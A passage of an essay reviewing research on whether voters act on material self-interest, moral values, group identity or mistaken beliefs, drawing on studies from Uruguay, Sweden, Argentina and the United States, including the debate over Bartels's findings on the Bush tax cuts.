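where $y_i$ is household $i$'s support for the government and $N_i$ is how far its predicted income lies above the cut-off. The term $f(N_i)$ lets support change gradually with income, and $u_i$ stands for everything else. The term $\mathbf{1}(N_i < 0)$ equals 1 for households that qualified and 0 for the rest, so $\beta_1$ is the sudden jump in support at the cut-off. If nothing else jumps there, the money must have caused it. Households could hardly have cheated their way in, because researchers wrote the formula months after the households had answered the questions.

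About eighteen months into the scheme, support for the government was around 91 per cent among households that qualified and 77 per cent among those that didn't. The published estimates of the effect are slightly smaller than that gap, at 11 to 13 points. The estimates measure whether people thought the government was better than the previous one, not how they voted, because Uruguay held no national election in those years.

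Manacorda and colleagues' working paper still found a gap of between 8 and 12 points in early 2008, a few months after the payments stopped. By then, both groups were equally likely to be getting cash from a successor programme. But the former PANES households in that programme were still treated somewhat better, because they had their food cards while the newcomers were waiting for theirs.

Manacorda and colleagues think that recipients had learned which party would look after people like them. Gratitude would also explain the result, and the researchers can't fully separate the two explanations. The difference matters for predicting later votes. If the party now planned to cut benefits, a grateful voter might stay loyal, but a voter who was looking after her future income would not.

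### A promise to Swedish parents

In 1994, during a budget crisis, Sweden's Social Democrats campaigned on cutting support for parents of young children. A family with two children under five could expect to lose about 150 euros a month, according to *Promise voters to pad their wallets, and they will listen* (Jordahl 2015). Four years later, the party promised to cap childcare fees, which would save a typical family with two children in care about 113 euros a month.

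Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2008), in *Selfish and Prospective*, compared parents whose youngest child was under five with parents whose youngest was between 6 and 11, who had little at stake either time. These are the shares of each group that voted for the Social Democrats or their ally, the Left Party, worked out from their estimates:

| Youngest child | 1991 | 1994 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
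| Aged 0–4 | 40% | 49% | 54% |
| Aged 6–11 | 39% | 60% | 52% |

In 1994, the left gained 21.5 points among parents of older children but only 8.9 among parents of younger ones, so the estimated effect of the threatened cuts was 12.6 points. In 1998, the left lost 8.5 points among parents of older children but gained 5 among parents of younger ones, so the estimated effect of the promise was 13.5 points. The gap between the two groups had hardly changed in the three elections before 1994.

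The margins of error are wide, so each effect could be as small as one point or as large as 25. Still, a general drift among young parents would not easily explain two effects in opposite directions, both matching what the party had offered. People also don't seem to have been voting for the good of families in general. Parents of six-year-olds had recently faced the same bills, yet only 17 to 19 per cent of parents of older children said family policy mattered to their vote, compared with 32 to 36 per cent of parents of younger children.

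When the cap came into force in 2002, the party gained no further support from it. The estimate for that election is a loss of 8 points, which could be chance. Elinder and colleagues conclude that parents vote on what they expect from a party rather than on what it has already given them. By 2002, however, two of the four centre-right parties had accepted the cap, so a parent who wanted to keep it no longer had to vote for the Social Democrats.

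If Americans respond to announcements in the same way, Republicans could have lost votes over the Medicaid cuts in November 2026, before the new work requirements took effect. But Sweden's parties fought over childcare throughout both campaigns, whereas the Trump voters in KFF's focus groups hadn't heard of the Medicaid proposals.

Many Swedes also admit to voting for their own benefit. Jordahl cites a survey in which 33 per cent said that they voted mainly out of self-interest, even though 60 per cent considered it unethical to do so. Since people tend to hide what they are ashamed of, the real share may be higher. (Of the same respondents, 59 per cent thought that other people voted mainly out of self-interest.)

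### Why personal finances look unimportant in surveys

In surveys, people's opinions of the national economy predict their votes much better than their own finances do. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet made this case for American elections in articles from 1979 and 1981. Voters who thought the national economy was doing badly tended to vote against the president's party, whether or not their own finances had suffered.

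Kinder and Kiewiet called this sociotropic voting. The psychologist Paul Meehl had introduced the word in 1977 to describe voters who take some account of other people's interests. Kinder and Kiewiet used it to mean voting based on the national economy, which need not be altruistic. A selfish voter may reason that if the government runs the economy badly, she will eventually lose her job.

Gerald Kramer objected in 1983 that such surveys can't show that voters neglect their own finances. Most changes in a household's income have nothing to do with the government. People get promoted, have babies or retire, and a sensible voter doesn't credit or blame the president for those changes.

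His objection is easy to put in numbers. Call the part of voter $i$'s income change that the government caused $g_i$, and everything else $e_i$. Suppose that votes respond to $g$ with strength $b$ and ignore $e$, and that the two are unrelated. A researcher who sees only the total change, $g_i + e_i$, will estimate a response of

$$b \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

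where $\mathrm{Var}$ measures how much each part varies between voters. If the government accounts for a tenth of the variation, the estimate will be a tenth of the true response. Voters who care a great deal about what the government does to their wallets will look as if they hardly care.

Opinions of the national economy have a different problem. All voters in an election are judging the same national economy, so when two of them disagree about whether it has improved, they differ in what they have noticed or what they want to believe. Some may just be praising the record of the party they already support.

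Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, tested Kramer's argument by linking respondents' answers in Sweden's 2010 election survey to their tax records. The incumbent government was the Alliance, a centre-right coalition. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether their own finances and Sweden's economy had got better or worse over the past year.

Healy and colleagues first used people's answers unadjusted, as earlier researchers had. They then used the tax records to isolate the part of people's answers about their own finances that reflected their actual incomes. The table gives their estimates of the rise in the chance of voting for the Alliance with each step up the scale, among working-age people whose households had stayed the same since 2006.

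| | Country's economy | Own finances |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers alone | 18 points | 5 points |
| Own finances tied to tax records | 15 points | 22 points |

So the usual method makes these voters look sociotropic, while with the better data their own finances appear at least as important as the country's. This fits Kramer's prediction, but the new estimate of 22 points is much less precise than the old one, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 40 points. The estimate may also be too high, because the calculation uses the level of each household's income as well as its latest change. Richer Swedes lean right anyway, which may account for some of the 22 points.

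Partisanship also affected the answers. Among people with similar incomes, Alliance voters rated their own finances about a quarter of a step higher than other voters did, and the country's economy about half a step higher. Some of the apparent effect of the national economy on people's votes is therefore an effect of their party on their opinion of the economy.

Healy and colleagues also looked at income changes in each year of the Alliance's term. Changes in the first year, when the government cut taxes on earnings, mattered most. Later changes, including those during the global recession, mattered much less. Voters seem to have rewarded the government for its own actions without blaming it for events it couldn't control. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Swedes vote only on promises, since the tax cut had been in place for years by 2010.

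The national economy can still matter more to who wins. *An Economic Analysis of Voting in Sweden* (Jordahl, 2002) found that between 1985 and 1994, personal economic conditions influenced individual votes almost as much as national ones did, but national conditions affected election results much more. This is probably because some households gain while others lose, so their votes partly cancel out, whereas a recession pushes most voters the same way.

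### Is sociotropic voting altruism?

Even a purely selfish voter has good reason to consider more than her own income. One household's income is a poor guide to how well a government is doing, because a single stroke of luck can outweigh everything else. In the average over a hundred households with similar jobs, the typical effect of luck shrinks to a tenth. Healy and colleagues suggest that voters may use the national economy in this way, as information about how people like themselves are doing. In their survey, people who knew more about politics rated Sweden's economy more favorably than people with similar incomes who knew less, which suggests that they had information from sources other than their own finances.

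An altruist would watch the national economy too, so her vote may look the same as the selfish voter's. To tell them apart, a researcher needs voters who know exactly what each option will pay them and everyone else. These voters can't learn anything about their own finances from other people's, so any who still take other people's finances into account must care about those people, or at least about treating them fairly.

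DeScioli and colleagues set up elections of this kind online. Ten people vote on where an imaginary village should build a road, and a computer assigns six of them to be artisans and four to be farmers. The road south pays the artisans more, and the farmers less, than the road north. Each participant receives the payoff in real cents. The table shows the three versions of the election.

| | Each artisan (north / south) | Each farmer (north / south) | Whole village (north / south) | Artisans voting north |
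|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 / 65 | 50 / 25 | 500 / 490 | 64% |
| Second | 45 / 55 | 50 / 35 | 470 / 470 | 47% |
| Third | 45 / 55 | 50 / 10 | 470 / 370 | 79% |

Self-interest clearly mattered, because more than 90 per cent of the farmers voted north each time, far more than the artisans. But in every version, many artisans voted to earn less. The second and third versions differed only in what each farmer would lose if the road went south, which rose from 15 cents to 40. An artisan would give up 10 cents if the road went north in both versions, yet the share of artisans who voted north rose from 47 per cent to 79.

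Whether an artisan should vote north depends on how much she cares about the other villagers. Suppose she values a cent for any of them as much as $w$ cents for herself. In the third version, the road north costs her 10 cents. The farmers gain 160 cents in total and the other five artisans lose 50, so the others gain 110 overall. She should vote north if $110w$ is more than 10, that is, if $w$ is above about 0.09. The threshold is 0.6 in the first version and 1 in the second.

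The artisans' votes follow the same order, and support for the road north is highest where voting for it requires the least concern for others. But a $w$ above 1 means caring about strangers more than about oneself, and it is hard to believe that 47 per cent of people do. Most of those who voted north in the second version probably wanted a more equal split. Someone using a decision model with one number for selfishness would misread this preference for equality as extraordinary generosity.

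These sums were tiny, and giving up 10 cents is different from giving up health insurance. DeScioli and colleagues reply that in other games people cooperate about as much when the stakes are 5 to 25 times larger, though raising the stakes that much here would still mean giving up only a few dollars. In a national election, an unselfish voter may give up even less, since one ballot almost never decides the result.

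The games also count against Sears's idea that politics brings out people's concern for the common good. In some groups, the village drew one person's choice from a box instead of counting votes, and the artisans in those groups were no more selfish than in the groups that voted. In the third version, the artisans were most generous when the instructions described the choice as a leader's, and 89 per cent of them chose north.

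DeScioli and colleagues also found that party, ideology and professed belief in equality did little or nothing to predict who would be generous and vote north. That may be because the game mixes how much people care about others with how much they care about equality. Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela and Shachar Kariv separated the two in a 2017 study, in which Americans divided money between themselves and someone else at varying rates of exchange. People who put equality ahead of the total payout were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012.

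Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, found a similar link among the richest 5 per cent of Americans. When they could change what other people earned for a task, rich participants moved less money to the lower-paid worker than the rest of the population did. This difference largely accounted for their greater opposition to redistribution. According to *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, only people who had become rich themselves were especially tolerant of inequality. People born into wealth had much the same idea of fairness as the general public, although higher taxes would cost them money too. This weakens the self-interested explanation that people with money to lose talk themselves into thinking inequality is fair.

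## Do values and group identity outweigh money?

Like ideas about fairness, people's views about whom they owe something to could lead them to vote against their material interests. Psychologists use the term universalists for people who apply the same moral rules to everyone, including strangers and foreigners. People with more communal values feel stronger duties to their family, town or country, and count loyalty and respect for authority as part of morality.

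In *Moral Values and Voting* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke gave 4,011 Americans a standard questionnaire on what matters to their judgements of right and wrong. Each person's score was the weight they put on universalist concerns (such as "denying rights") minus the weight they put on communal ones (such as "a lack of loyalty"). Someone whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the top sixth) was 21 percentage points less likely to have voted for Trump over Clinton in 2016. The scores were only weakly related to income, education or altruism. Communal people were no less generous, but they gave a larger share of their money and time close to home.

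These people answered in the autumn of 2017, so Trump's voters could have picked up some of their values from him. But Enke also compared US counties, using answers from before Trump entered politics to isolate the older part of local values, and that part still correlated with Trump's vote share. Party loyalty is a more serious rival explanation, since a lifelong Republican may learn from her party both whom to vote for and what to value. The Republican primaries help separate values from party loyalty, because all the candidates belonged to the same party. There too, universalists were less likely to choose Trump, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of universalism.

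These findings are correlations, so an unmeasured influence could explain them. Enke calculates that such influences would eliminate the general-election result if they distorted it only 40 per cent as much as the measured ones did. That is a low threshold, although some of the measured influences, such as religion, probably shape people's values.

Moral values also predicted votes better than income did, but this doesn't prove that values outweigh money, because values were measured more thoroughly. The moral score came from 24 questions, while a household's income bracket is a poor guide to what it would gain from a tariff or a stronger union. Many voters also don't have to choose between their values and their finances. A universalist on a low income, for example, can vote Democratic for both moral and financial reasons. To find out which counts for more, researchers need to study people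 whose values and financial interests conflict.

### Can richer people better afford to vote on their values?

Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, compared exactly these people. They start from a model in which everyone has values, but people give them more weight in the voting booth as they get richer. Suppose that, judged by her finances alone, a voter is better off by $m$ under the Republicans' economic policy than under the Democrats'. Republican social policy suits her values better by $v$. Either number is negative if the Democrats suit her better. In simplified form, her overall preference for the Republicans is

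$$D = [1 - w(y)]\,m + w(y)\,v$$

where $w(y)$ is the weight on values, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises with income $y$. The higher $D$ is, the likelier she is to vote Republican, though the particular candidates and chance also play a part. The table uses invented numbers, with a weight on values of 0.3 for poor voters and 0.6 for rich ones.

| | Finances ($m$) | Values ($v$) | Preference for Republicans ($D$) |
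|---|---|---|---|
| Poor moral conservative | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Rich moral liberal | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Poor moral liberal | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Rich moral conservative | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The poor conservative and the rich liberal are opposites in income and ideology, but both lean Democratic, and only the rich liberal does so against her financial interest.

Income also has a bigger effect on conservatives. Getting rich raises $D$ by 1.4 for the moral conservative but by 0.8 for the moral liberal. For someone with extremely liberal values, say a $v$ of −4, it would lower $D$ slightly, from −1.9 to −2.0. That may explain what Gelman and colleagues found in Mississippi and Connecticut. If people in the richer states are more morally liberal, income should predict their votes less well. Enke and colleagues find that income predicts Republican voting more strongly among moral conservatives, both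 in the American National Election Studies and in the survey about 2016. Among the most liberal quarter of people in that survey, richer people were less likely to vote Republican.

The model depends on people giving more weight to values as their income rises. To check this, Enke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 Americans online, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and a smaller group of independents. Respondents gave their opinions on five social issues (immigration, affirmative action, free speech, abortion and LGBTQ rights) and five economic ones (the minimum wage, taxes on the rich, taxes on business, health care and fossil fuel taxes). They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each mattered to their choice of candidate.

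The average social issue got 9 points and the average economic issue got 11. The weight on each social issue rose 13 per cent, from 8.4 points in the lowest income category (under $10,000 a year) to 9.5 in the highest (at least $150,000).

This difference is small. Across all five social issues, it raises the total from 42 points to between 47 and 48, so even the richest respondents gave more than half of their points to economic issues. Income alone accounted for almost none of the variation in people's answers. Religion mattered more. The most religious people gave each social issue about 3 points more than the least religious people with similar incomes.

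It is also unclear how well the points measure what drives a vote. People often don't know why they chose as they did, and some may want to look like the sort of voter who cares about health care. The labels "social" and "economic" don't correspond exactly to values and money either. A white job applicant might give points to affirmative action out of self-interest, as Weeden and Kurzban would expect, and a rich socialist might give points to taxes on the rich out of conviction. Because everyone has 100 points, the survey can't show whether richer people care more about abortion or just less about the minimum wage. The points also don't measure what people would give up for an issue. Someone who gives abortion 20 points and health care 10 might not be willing to lose her health insurance to get the abortion policy she wants.

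Bartels's estimates, which come from reported votes, offer some support for the points survey's result. Abortion counted for more, relative to government spending, among white graduates than among white voters without degrees. But Bartels divided people by education, and in the points survey a degree made no clear difference among people with similar incomes, so the two results may not describe the same thing.

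How people voted is better evidence. Enke and colleagues compared voters in the top and bottom thirds by income and by moral conservatism. Rich moral liberals voted Democratic over 20 percentage points more often than poor moral conservatives voted Republican. This gap appeared in both the election studies from 1988 to 2020 and the separate data on 2016, and a clear gap remained after adjusting for the Democrats' larger share of the vote in both surveys. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) keep this finding in the published version of the paper and caution against the idea that values drive working-class voters in particular.

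So Frank was probably looking for the effect in the wrong class. Still, some of these rich liberals, such as two teachers married to each other, may lose little or nothing under Democratic tax plans.

Another explanation for the rising weight on values is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who has plenty. A rich liberal who gives up 3,000 dollars may feel it less than a poor conservative would feel the loss of 500. But rich people also have more income to tax, which would make money matter more to their vote, and Enke and colleagues don't commit to a cause. Either way, when a voter gets a large raise and then switches to voting on abortion, a learning system should allow that she may care about abortion exactly as much as she did before.

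### Caring about a group

Someone in Angel Strong's heavily Republican county might vote Republican mainly because people like her do, and economists have modeled how such loyalties work.

In an influential model from 2009, Moses Shayo assumed that people care about their own income and also about the standing of the group they identify with. In simplified form, a person who identifies with group $g$ has utility

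$$U = \pi + a S_g - b d_g$$

where $\pi$ is her own income, $S_g$ is the group's status and $d_g$ is how different she feels from its typical member. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how much status and difference matter to her. She tends to identify with whichever group makes the total highest, without necessarily deciding to.

A poor worker could identify with her class or with her nation. If she identifies with her class, a tax on the rich gives her money and also raises her group's standing. If she identifies with her nation, she still gains the money, but narrowing the gap between classes does much less for her group's standing, so she wants less redistribution. The nation is also an especially attractive group for poor people because their class offers them little status. Low taxes can therefore sustain themselves, because they leave the poor with low standing, which leads more of them to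 identify with the nation and fewer to demand higher taxes.

Shayo found in data from modern democracies that the poor identify with their nation more than the rich do, that people who identify with their nation tend to want less redistribution, and that countries with more such people redistribute less. Other differences between countries could explain the last pattern.

Esteban Klor and Shayo tested the conflict between money and group loyalty in a laboratory experiment published in 2010. The participants came from two groups that existed outside the laboratory. They received random incomes, then voted on how heavily to tax those incomes, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone. A tax could therefore help a participant but hurt her group. Suppose she has 40 tokens, the average participant has 60, and the members of her own group average 80. With a 50 per cent tax, she would gain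 10 tokens, but the members of her group would lose an average of 10 each.

Some participants systematically moved away from the rate that paid them most and towards the rate that favoured their group, but only when this did not cost them too much. Klor and Shayo could rule out a preference for equality or for a larger total as the explanation. Because incomes were assigned at random, they could also rule out that richer participants had different politics to begin with. The experiment is good evidence that people will give up some money for their group, but only up to a limit. It doesn't show where that limit lies when the stake is health insurance.

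Group members may also vote together without caring much about the group's welfare. Shayo (2020), in *Social Identity and Economic Policy*, reviews evidence that people favour fellow members and conform to the group's norms. When someone votes to conform, her vote reflects what the group expects of her, which may differ from what she believes and from what would help the group.

### How identity changes beliefs

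Shayo's worker knows what a tax would bring her. In a different model, Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini (2021), in *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict*, suppose that identifying with a group also distorts what people believe. A voter who identifies with a group remembers the facts and opinions that set it apart from its opponents and neglects the rest. Her belief moves from $x$ to

$$x + \theta(\bar{x}_{\text{own}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}})$$

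where $\bar{x}_{\text{own}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{other}}$ are the average undistorted beliefs in her own group and the opposing one, and $\theta$ is the strength of the distortion.

Suppose a culturally conservative worker has good reason to expect an income of 40,000 dollars a year. The average is 30,000 in the lower class and 90,000 in the upper class. If $\theta$ is 0.25 and she identifies with the lower class, her expectation falls by a quarter of the 60,000-dollar gap, to 25,000. She is then too pessimistic about her income, so she wants more redistribution than her actual prospects justify. Now suppose she comes to see herself mainly as a cultural conservative. If conservatives average 55,000 dollars and progressives 65,000, her expectation is 37,500 dollars. Her finances haven't changed, but she wants less redistribution. Her opinions on immigration also move further from those of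 progressives.

In this model, when she stops voting with her class, she has become more accurate about her own income, because class identity had led her to exaggerate how badly off she was. A commentator who saw her vote change might instead conclude that culture had blinded her to her interests.

According to Bonomi and colleagues, voters identify with their side of whichever division involves the most conflict, so an argument over immigration can make them switch from identifying by class to identifying by culture. Economic losses can have the same effect. If imports destroy jobs held mostly by less-educated, culturally conservative workers, conservatives and progressives come to differ more in income as well as in opinion, and the cultural division becomes sharper. Some of the people hurt by trade then ask for less redistribution, although Meltzer and Richard's model predicts they would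 ask for more.

Survey trends fit this story without proving it. Using the American National Election Studies, Bonomi and colleagues find that the correlation between views on redistribution and views on culture more than doubled between 2008 and 2016, including among independents. By contrast, *Latent Polarization* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2025) finds that the division in Americans' underlying values has stayed about the same for forty years, and that the two parties' voters have come to line up with it since the 1990s. Questions about general values may miss changes in opinion on particular policies, or voters' identities may have changed less than the parties did. Gennaioli and Tabellini's *Identity Politics* extends the earlier model to include parties that spread stereotypes to win votes.

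The best test so far is an experiment in *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026), in which 12,960 Americans gave their views on ten issues and chose the enemies they found most threatening. One list had economic enemies, such as "Billionaires who evade taxes", trade union activists and lazy welfare claimants, and the other had cultural enemies, such as evangelicals and supporters of Black Lives Matter. The control group gave their views before choosing any enemies. The others gave theirs after choosing one enemy, economic or cultural, and describing the people who shared their fear of it.

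Participants received no new information, but disagreement between the opposing groups grew by 8 to 35 per cent, depending on the issue. Their beliefs about facts shifted as well as their opinions on policy. After thinking about economic enemies, for instance, people on the progressive side believed that inequality had risen more and that immigrants committed less crime. The groups had started only about two points apart on a ten-point scale, so most shifts were a fraction of a point. The pattern also held among independents, so it is hard to attribute to party loyalty alone.

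The results warrant some caution because, before giving each of their own views, people in the treated groups also had to say whether the two sides disagreed on that issue. That question encourages people to answer on behalf of their side, so they may have been showing loyalty without changing their minds. Gennaioli and colleagues also measured answers given within minutes of the prompt. A year-long campaign could have a larger effect, or voters might get used to it.

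### Status, hardship and the 2016 election

People care about their own standing too. In a 2004 NBER working paper, *Neighbors as Negatives*, Erzo Luttmer found that Americans with the same income reported being less happy when their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. By itself, this should make people with richer neighbours more supportive of taxing the rich.

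But people also compare themselves with those who earn less. Ilyana Kuziemko and three colleagues reported in 2014 that workers who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it. Some of them might have got a raise, but they would have lost their lead over the people below them. If these workers cared more about their rank than about the extra pay, an observer who counted only wages would be wrong to call their opposition a mistake.

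After Trump's victory in 2016, there was a long argument about the role of status. The political scientist Diana Mutz analysed a survey of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. People whose finances had worsened were not noticeably more likely to move towards Trump, but changes in opinions on trade and China were associated with changes in the vote. In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), Mutz concluded that members of dominant groups, such as white Americans, Christians and men, felt they were losing their position, both at home and in the world.

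The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed the same data that year and disagreed. Morgan argued that answers from a single point in time can't separate the two motives, and that the changes between 2012 and 2016 are consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. Much of the dispute is about what the questions measure. Mutz treated hostility to trade and fear of China as signs of threatened status, but a machinist whose employer competes with Chinese factories has a material reason for both. Mutz defended the original conclusion in a reply.

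Morgan has the stronger argument. Mutz's result on personal finances is also open to Kramer's old objection about income changes that the government didn't cause, and a voter can fear for her job before she has lost any money. So Mutz's data can't rule out hardship, though that doesn't make it the right explanation.

Morris Fiorina, another political scientist, doubts that anyone can say how much of such a vote was economic and how much was cultural, because the two may be impossible to separate. An invented example shows how this could be true even with perfect data. Suppose the share of voters who switch to a candidate is 10 per cent among those with no grievance, 15 per cent among those who have only lost a job or are only angry about immigration, and 40 per cent among those with both grievances. Removing either grievance from the last group would cut its figure by 25 points. Those two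 cuts add up to 50 points, but the two grievances together raise the figure by only 30, so there is no single correct way to divide the 30 points into economic and cultural shares. And if losing a job is what made people angry about immigration, as Bonomi and colleagues would expect, even treating the two grievances as separate is questionable.

### Is identity a value or a mistake?

In Shayo's model, identity is a value, so a worker who identifies with her nation would vote the same way even if she knew exactly what a tax would bring her. Bonomi and colleagues instead treat identity as a source of error, and their worker might change her vote if she knew her real prospects.

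Group identity probably shapes both people's values and their factual beliefs. Strong's faith gave her a reason to vote on abortion that budget figures could not refute. But she also thought that too many people around her relied on the government. That is partly a factual belief, and living among Republicans may have influenced it. A programmer would filter out her religion by treating every effect of group identity as bias, or preserve any false beliefs she had about her neighbours by treating every effect as a value.

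Opinions on policy are harder to sort, because they moved in the enemies experiment too. Suppose a woman rates her support for the estate tax at 6 out of 10 on an ordinary day, and at 7 after spending a few minutes describing billionaires who evade taxes. She has learned nothing new, and neither rating can be checked against a fact. Thinking about billionaires may have distorted her view of the tax, or it may have reminded her why she supports it.

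## How many of these votes rest on mistaken beliefs?

A woman who wavers between 6 and 7 on the estate tax may also be wrong about who pays it, which an observer can check. In the early 2000s, the tax applied only to the richest one or two per cent of Americans. But *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (Bartels, 2003) cites a survey in which 49 per cent of people thought that most families had to pay it when someone died, and another 18 per cent didn't know. A shop assistant who votes for a candidate to spare her children this tax is mistaken about what the policy does.

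Voters can also be mistaken about who proposed a policy. In early 2017, the polling firm Morning Consult found that about a third of Americans either thought that Obamacare and the Affordable Care Act were different policies or weren't sure. Someone insured through the Act could have voted to repeal Obamacare and expected to keep her insurance.

Voters can also be mistaken about themselves. A voter may think she earns about as much as most people when most people earn more, or she may misjudge her future income. In a 1999 Newsweek poll, 1 per cent of Americans called themselves wealthy, but another 41 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that they would become wealthy. Because future income is unknown, an observer can rarely say that one person's hopes are false, only that too many people share them for all of them to come true.

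### Did ignorance explain support for the Bush tax cuts?

In 2001, Congress cut income taxes and began to phase out the estate tax. By one estimate, the richest 1 per cent of households got 36 per cent of the benefits and the poorest 60 per cent got 20 per cent. In the American National Election Studies survey of 2002, 42 per cent of people favoured the tax cut, 17 per cent opposed it and 41 per cent hadn't thought about it or didn't know. Nearly 70 per cent wanted to abolish the estate tax.

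Bartels looked for the people with the most reasons to keep the estate tax. They had family incomes under $50,000, wanted more government spending, regretted that inequality had grown, thought government policy contributed to it, and said rich people paid too little tax. Only 146 people fitted this description, and 66 per cent of them wanted to abolish the tax.

Bartels attributes much of this to "misplaced self-interest". People who thought their own taxes were too high were more likely to favour abolition, although it would have saved almost none of them any money. Their views on how much rich people paid hardly mattered once Bartels controlled for party, ideology and views on spending. If that is right, many of these people were trying to protect their own finances and were wrong about whether abolition would help.

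But some of them had other reasons. In the survey about who pays the tax, 69 per cent of those who favoured abolition agreed that the tax might affect them someday, but 92 per cent agreed that the money had already been taxed. About a quarter of all respondents would have abolished the tax even if it fell only on estates worth $25 million or more. Telling these people that few families pay it would not answer their objection.

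In a small experiment, the 2002 survey asked half of the respondents about the tax cut that "Congress passed" and the other half about the one that "President Bush signed". Mentioning Bush raised support from 38 to 46 per cent, but it also raised opposition slightly, because fewer people said that they hadn't thought about it. Among people with an opinion, about 70 per cent were in favour either way, but their reasons seem to have differed. When only Congress was mentioned, almost everyone who thought their own taxes were too high supported the cut, while people content with their taxes split about evenly. When Bush was mentioned, people's views of their own taxes mattered much less. So a voter who doesn't know whose policy it is may judge it on quite different grounds from one who does, even if the poll totals look the same.

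Bartels's most disputed claim, as stated in the published version (Bartels 2005), is that the strong support for the tax cut was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance". Interviewers had rated each person's knowledge of politics, and Bartels used these ratings to compare better- and worse-informed people of the same party and income. On a scale from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour), predicted support fell from 0.84 among the least informed to −0.06 among the best informed.

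That calculation assumes that knowledge moves everyone's opinion in the same direction by the same amount. Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2007) dropped this assumption in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"* and found that the pattern differed by ideology and party. Among liberals and Democrats, about half of those rated average or lower for knowledge supported the tax cut, compared with just over a third of those rated very high. Among conservatives, support rose with knowledge from 82 to 88 per cent, and among Republicans from 89 to 96 per cent.

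The increases among conservatives are small enough to be chance, and Lupia and colleagues found no significant effect of knowledge in either direction when they ran regressions for this group. The safer claim is that well-informed conservatives supported the cut no less than other conservatives did. That is still enough to show that ignorance wasn't the reason for their support.

Bartels replied in *Homer Gets a Warm Hug* (2007) that even on this analysis, a fully informed public would have been lukewarm at best. The raw percentages don't clearly support this. In a public split equally between Democrats and Republicans, support would fall only from about 70 per cent among the less informed to about 65 among the best informed. Bartels gets a much bigger drop by correcting for errors in the interviewers' ratings. These were rough, since the ratings that the same person got before and after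 the election had a correlation of only 0.35. But by Bartels's own estimates, almost none of the least informed had an opinion on the tax cut, so the correction can't help much with them, and the 0.84 is mostly a guess at what they would have thought if they had considered it.

Bartels's results on the estate tax are more useful, and they fit Lupia and colleagues' argument surprisingly well. Overall, better-informed people were no more or less likely to favour abolishing the tax. But among people who knew that inequality had grown and thought this was bad, predicted support for abolition fell from about 0.8 for the least informed to zero for the best informed. Among everyone else, it rose from less than 0.1 to about 0.9. People who knew more about politics seem to have been better at connecting the tax to what they already cared about. If so, a well-informed person's choices are better evidence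 of her values than a poorly informed person's are of hers.

### What changes when people learn the facts?

Well-informed people differ from others in many ways besides what they know. For example, they have heard more from their own party's politicians. A cleaner test is to give facts to randomly chosen people.

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues gave Americans interactive, personalized information online about income inequality, the link between top tax rates and economic growth, and the estate tax. They did this with about 4,000 people, then with another 6,000 to work out the reasons for the results. People's views about inequality changed a lot, but their views on taxes and benefits hardly changed.

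The estate tax was the exception. When people learned how few of those who die leave enough to pay it, support for the tax doubled. At first sight, this contradicts Bartels, who found no overall difference between informed and uninformed people. But the interviewers were rating general knowledge of politics, and someone can follow every election and still think that most families pay estate tax. (Doubling also has its limits. If a quarter of people want to keep the tax, as in 2002, doubling that only gets to a half.)

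Kuziemko and colleagues think the estate tax result was so large because people started out so badly misinformed. For the other policies, Americans' distrust of their government partly explains the results. When the researchers prompted people to think badly of the government, support for programmes that help the poor fell substantially. Someone who learns that inequality is worse than she thought, but expects the government to waste the money, has no reason to want higher taxes. Her opinion stays the same even though she understands the new fact and cares about it. This complicates any attempt to have a learning system correct people's beliefs and treat the opinions that don't change as values.

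*Misperceiving Inequality*, by Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman, seems at first to show that beliefs about inequality matter much more. It used international surveys in which people chose which of five diagrams best matched their country's income distribution. People did only slightly better than chance. Across countries, demand for redistribution was correlated with perceived inequality, but hardly at all with actual inequality.

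When Kuziemko and colleagues changed what Americans believed about inequality, the participants' policy views changed very little, so people might not want much more redistribution even if they knew the truth about inequality. Some of the pattern Gimpelson and Treisman found may therefore arise because people who already want redistribution see more inequality around them. This explanation also fits Gennaioli and colleagues' enemies experiment, in which just thinking about rich tax evaders made progressives believe that inequality had risen more.

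### Learning one's place in the income distribution

For someone voting on her own finances, her income rank should matter more than the national level of inequality. *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz, 2012) reports a 2009 survey of 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires. Interviewers told respondents that Argentina had 10 million households and asked how many had a lower income than their own. Only about 15 per cent placed themselves in the correct tenth of the income distribution. People in the poorest fifth placed themselves near the middle on average, and 97 per cent of those in the richest fifth placed themselves too low.

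Cruces and colleagues think people judge the country by those around them, so a family that is comfortable by the standards of a poor neighbourhood will overestimate its national rank. In line with this, a household's rank in its own area predicted where it placed itself nationally, even among households with the same income. The link was weaker for people who said they had friends from all social classes.

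The interviewers then told a random half of the respondents how many households actually earned less than theirs, and whether they had guessed too high or too low. Afterwards, all respondents said whether the government should help poor people by giving them money, giving them food, and finding them jobs. The table shows the average share of these three policies that each group supported.

| | Told their rank | Not told |
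|---|---|---|
| Had placed themselves too high by more than one tenth | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Had placed themselves too high by any amount | 53.8% | 50.9% |
| Had been right | 53.2% | 49.5% |
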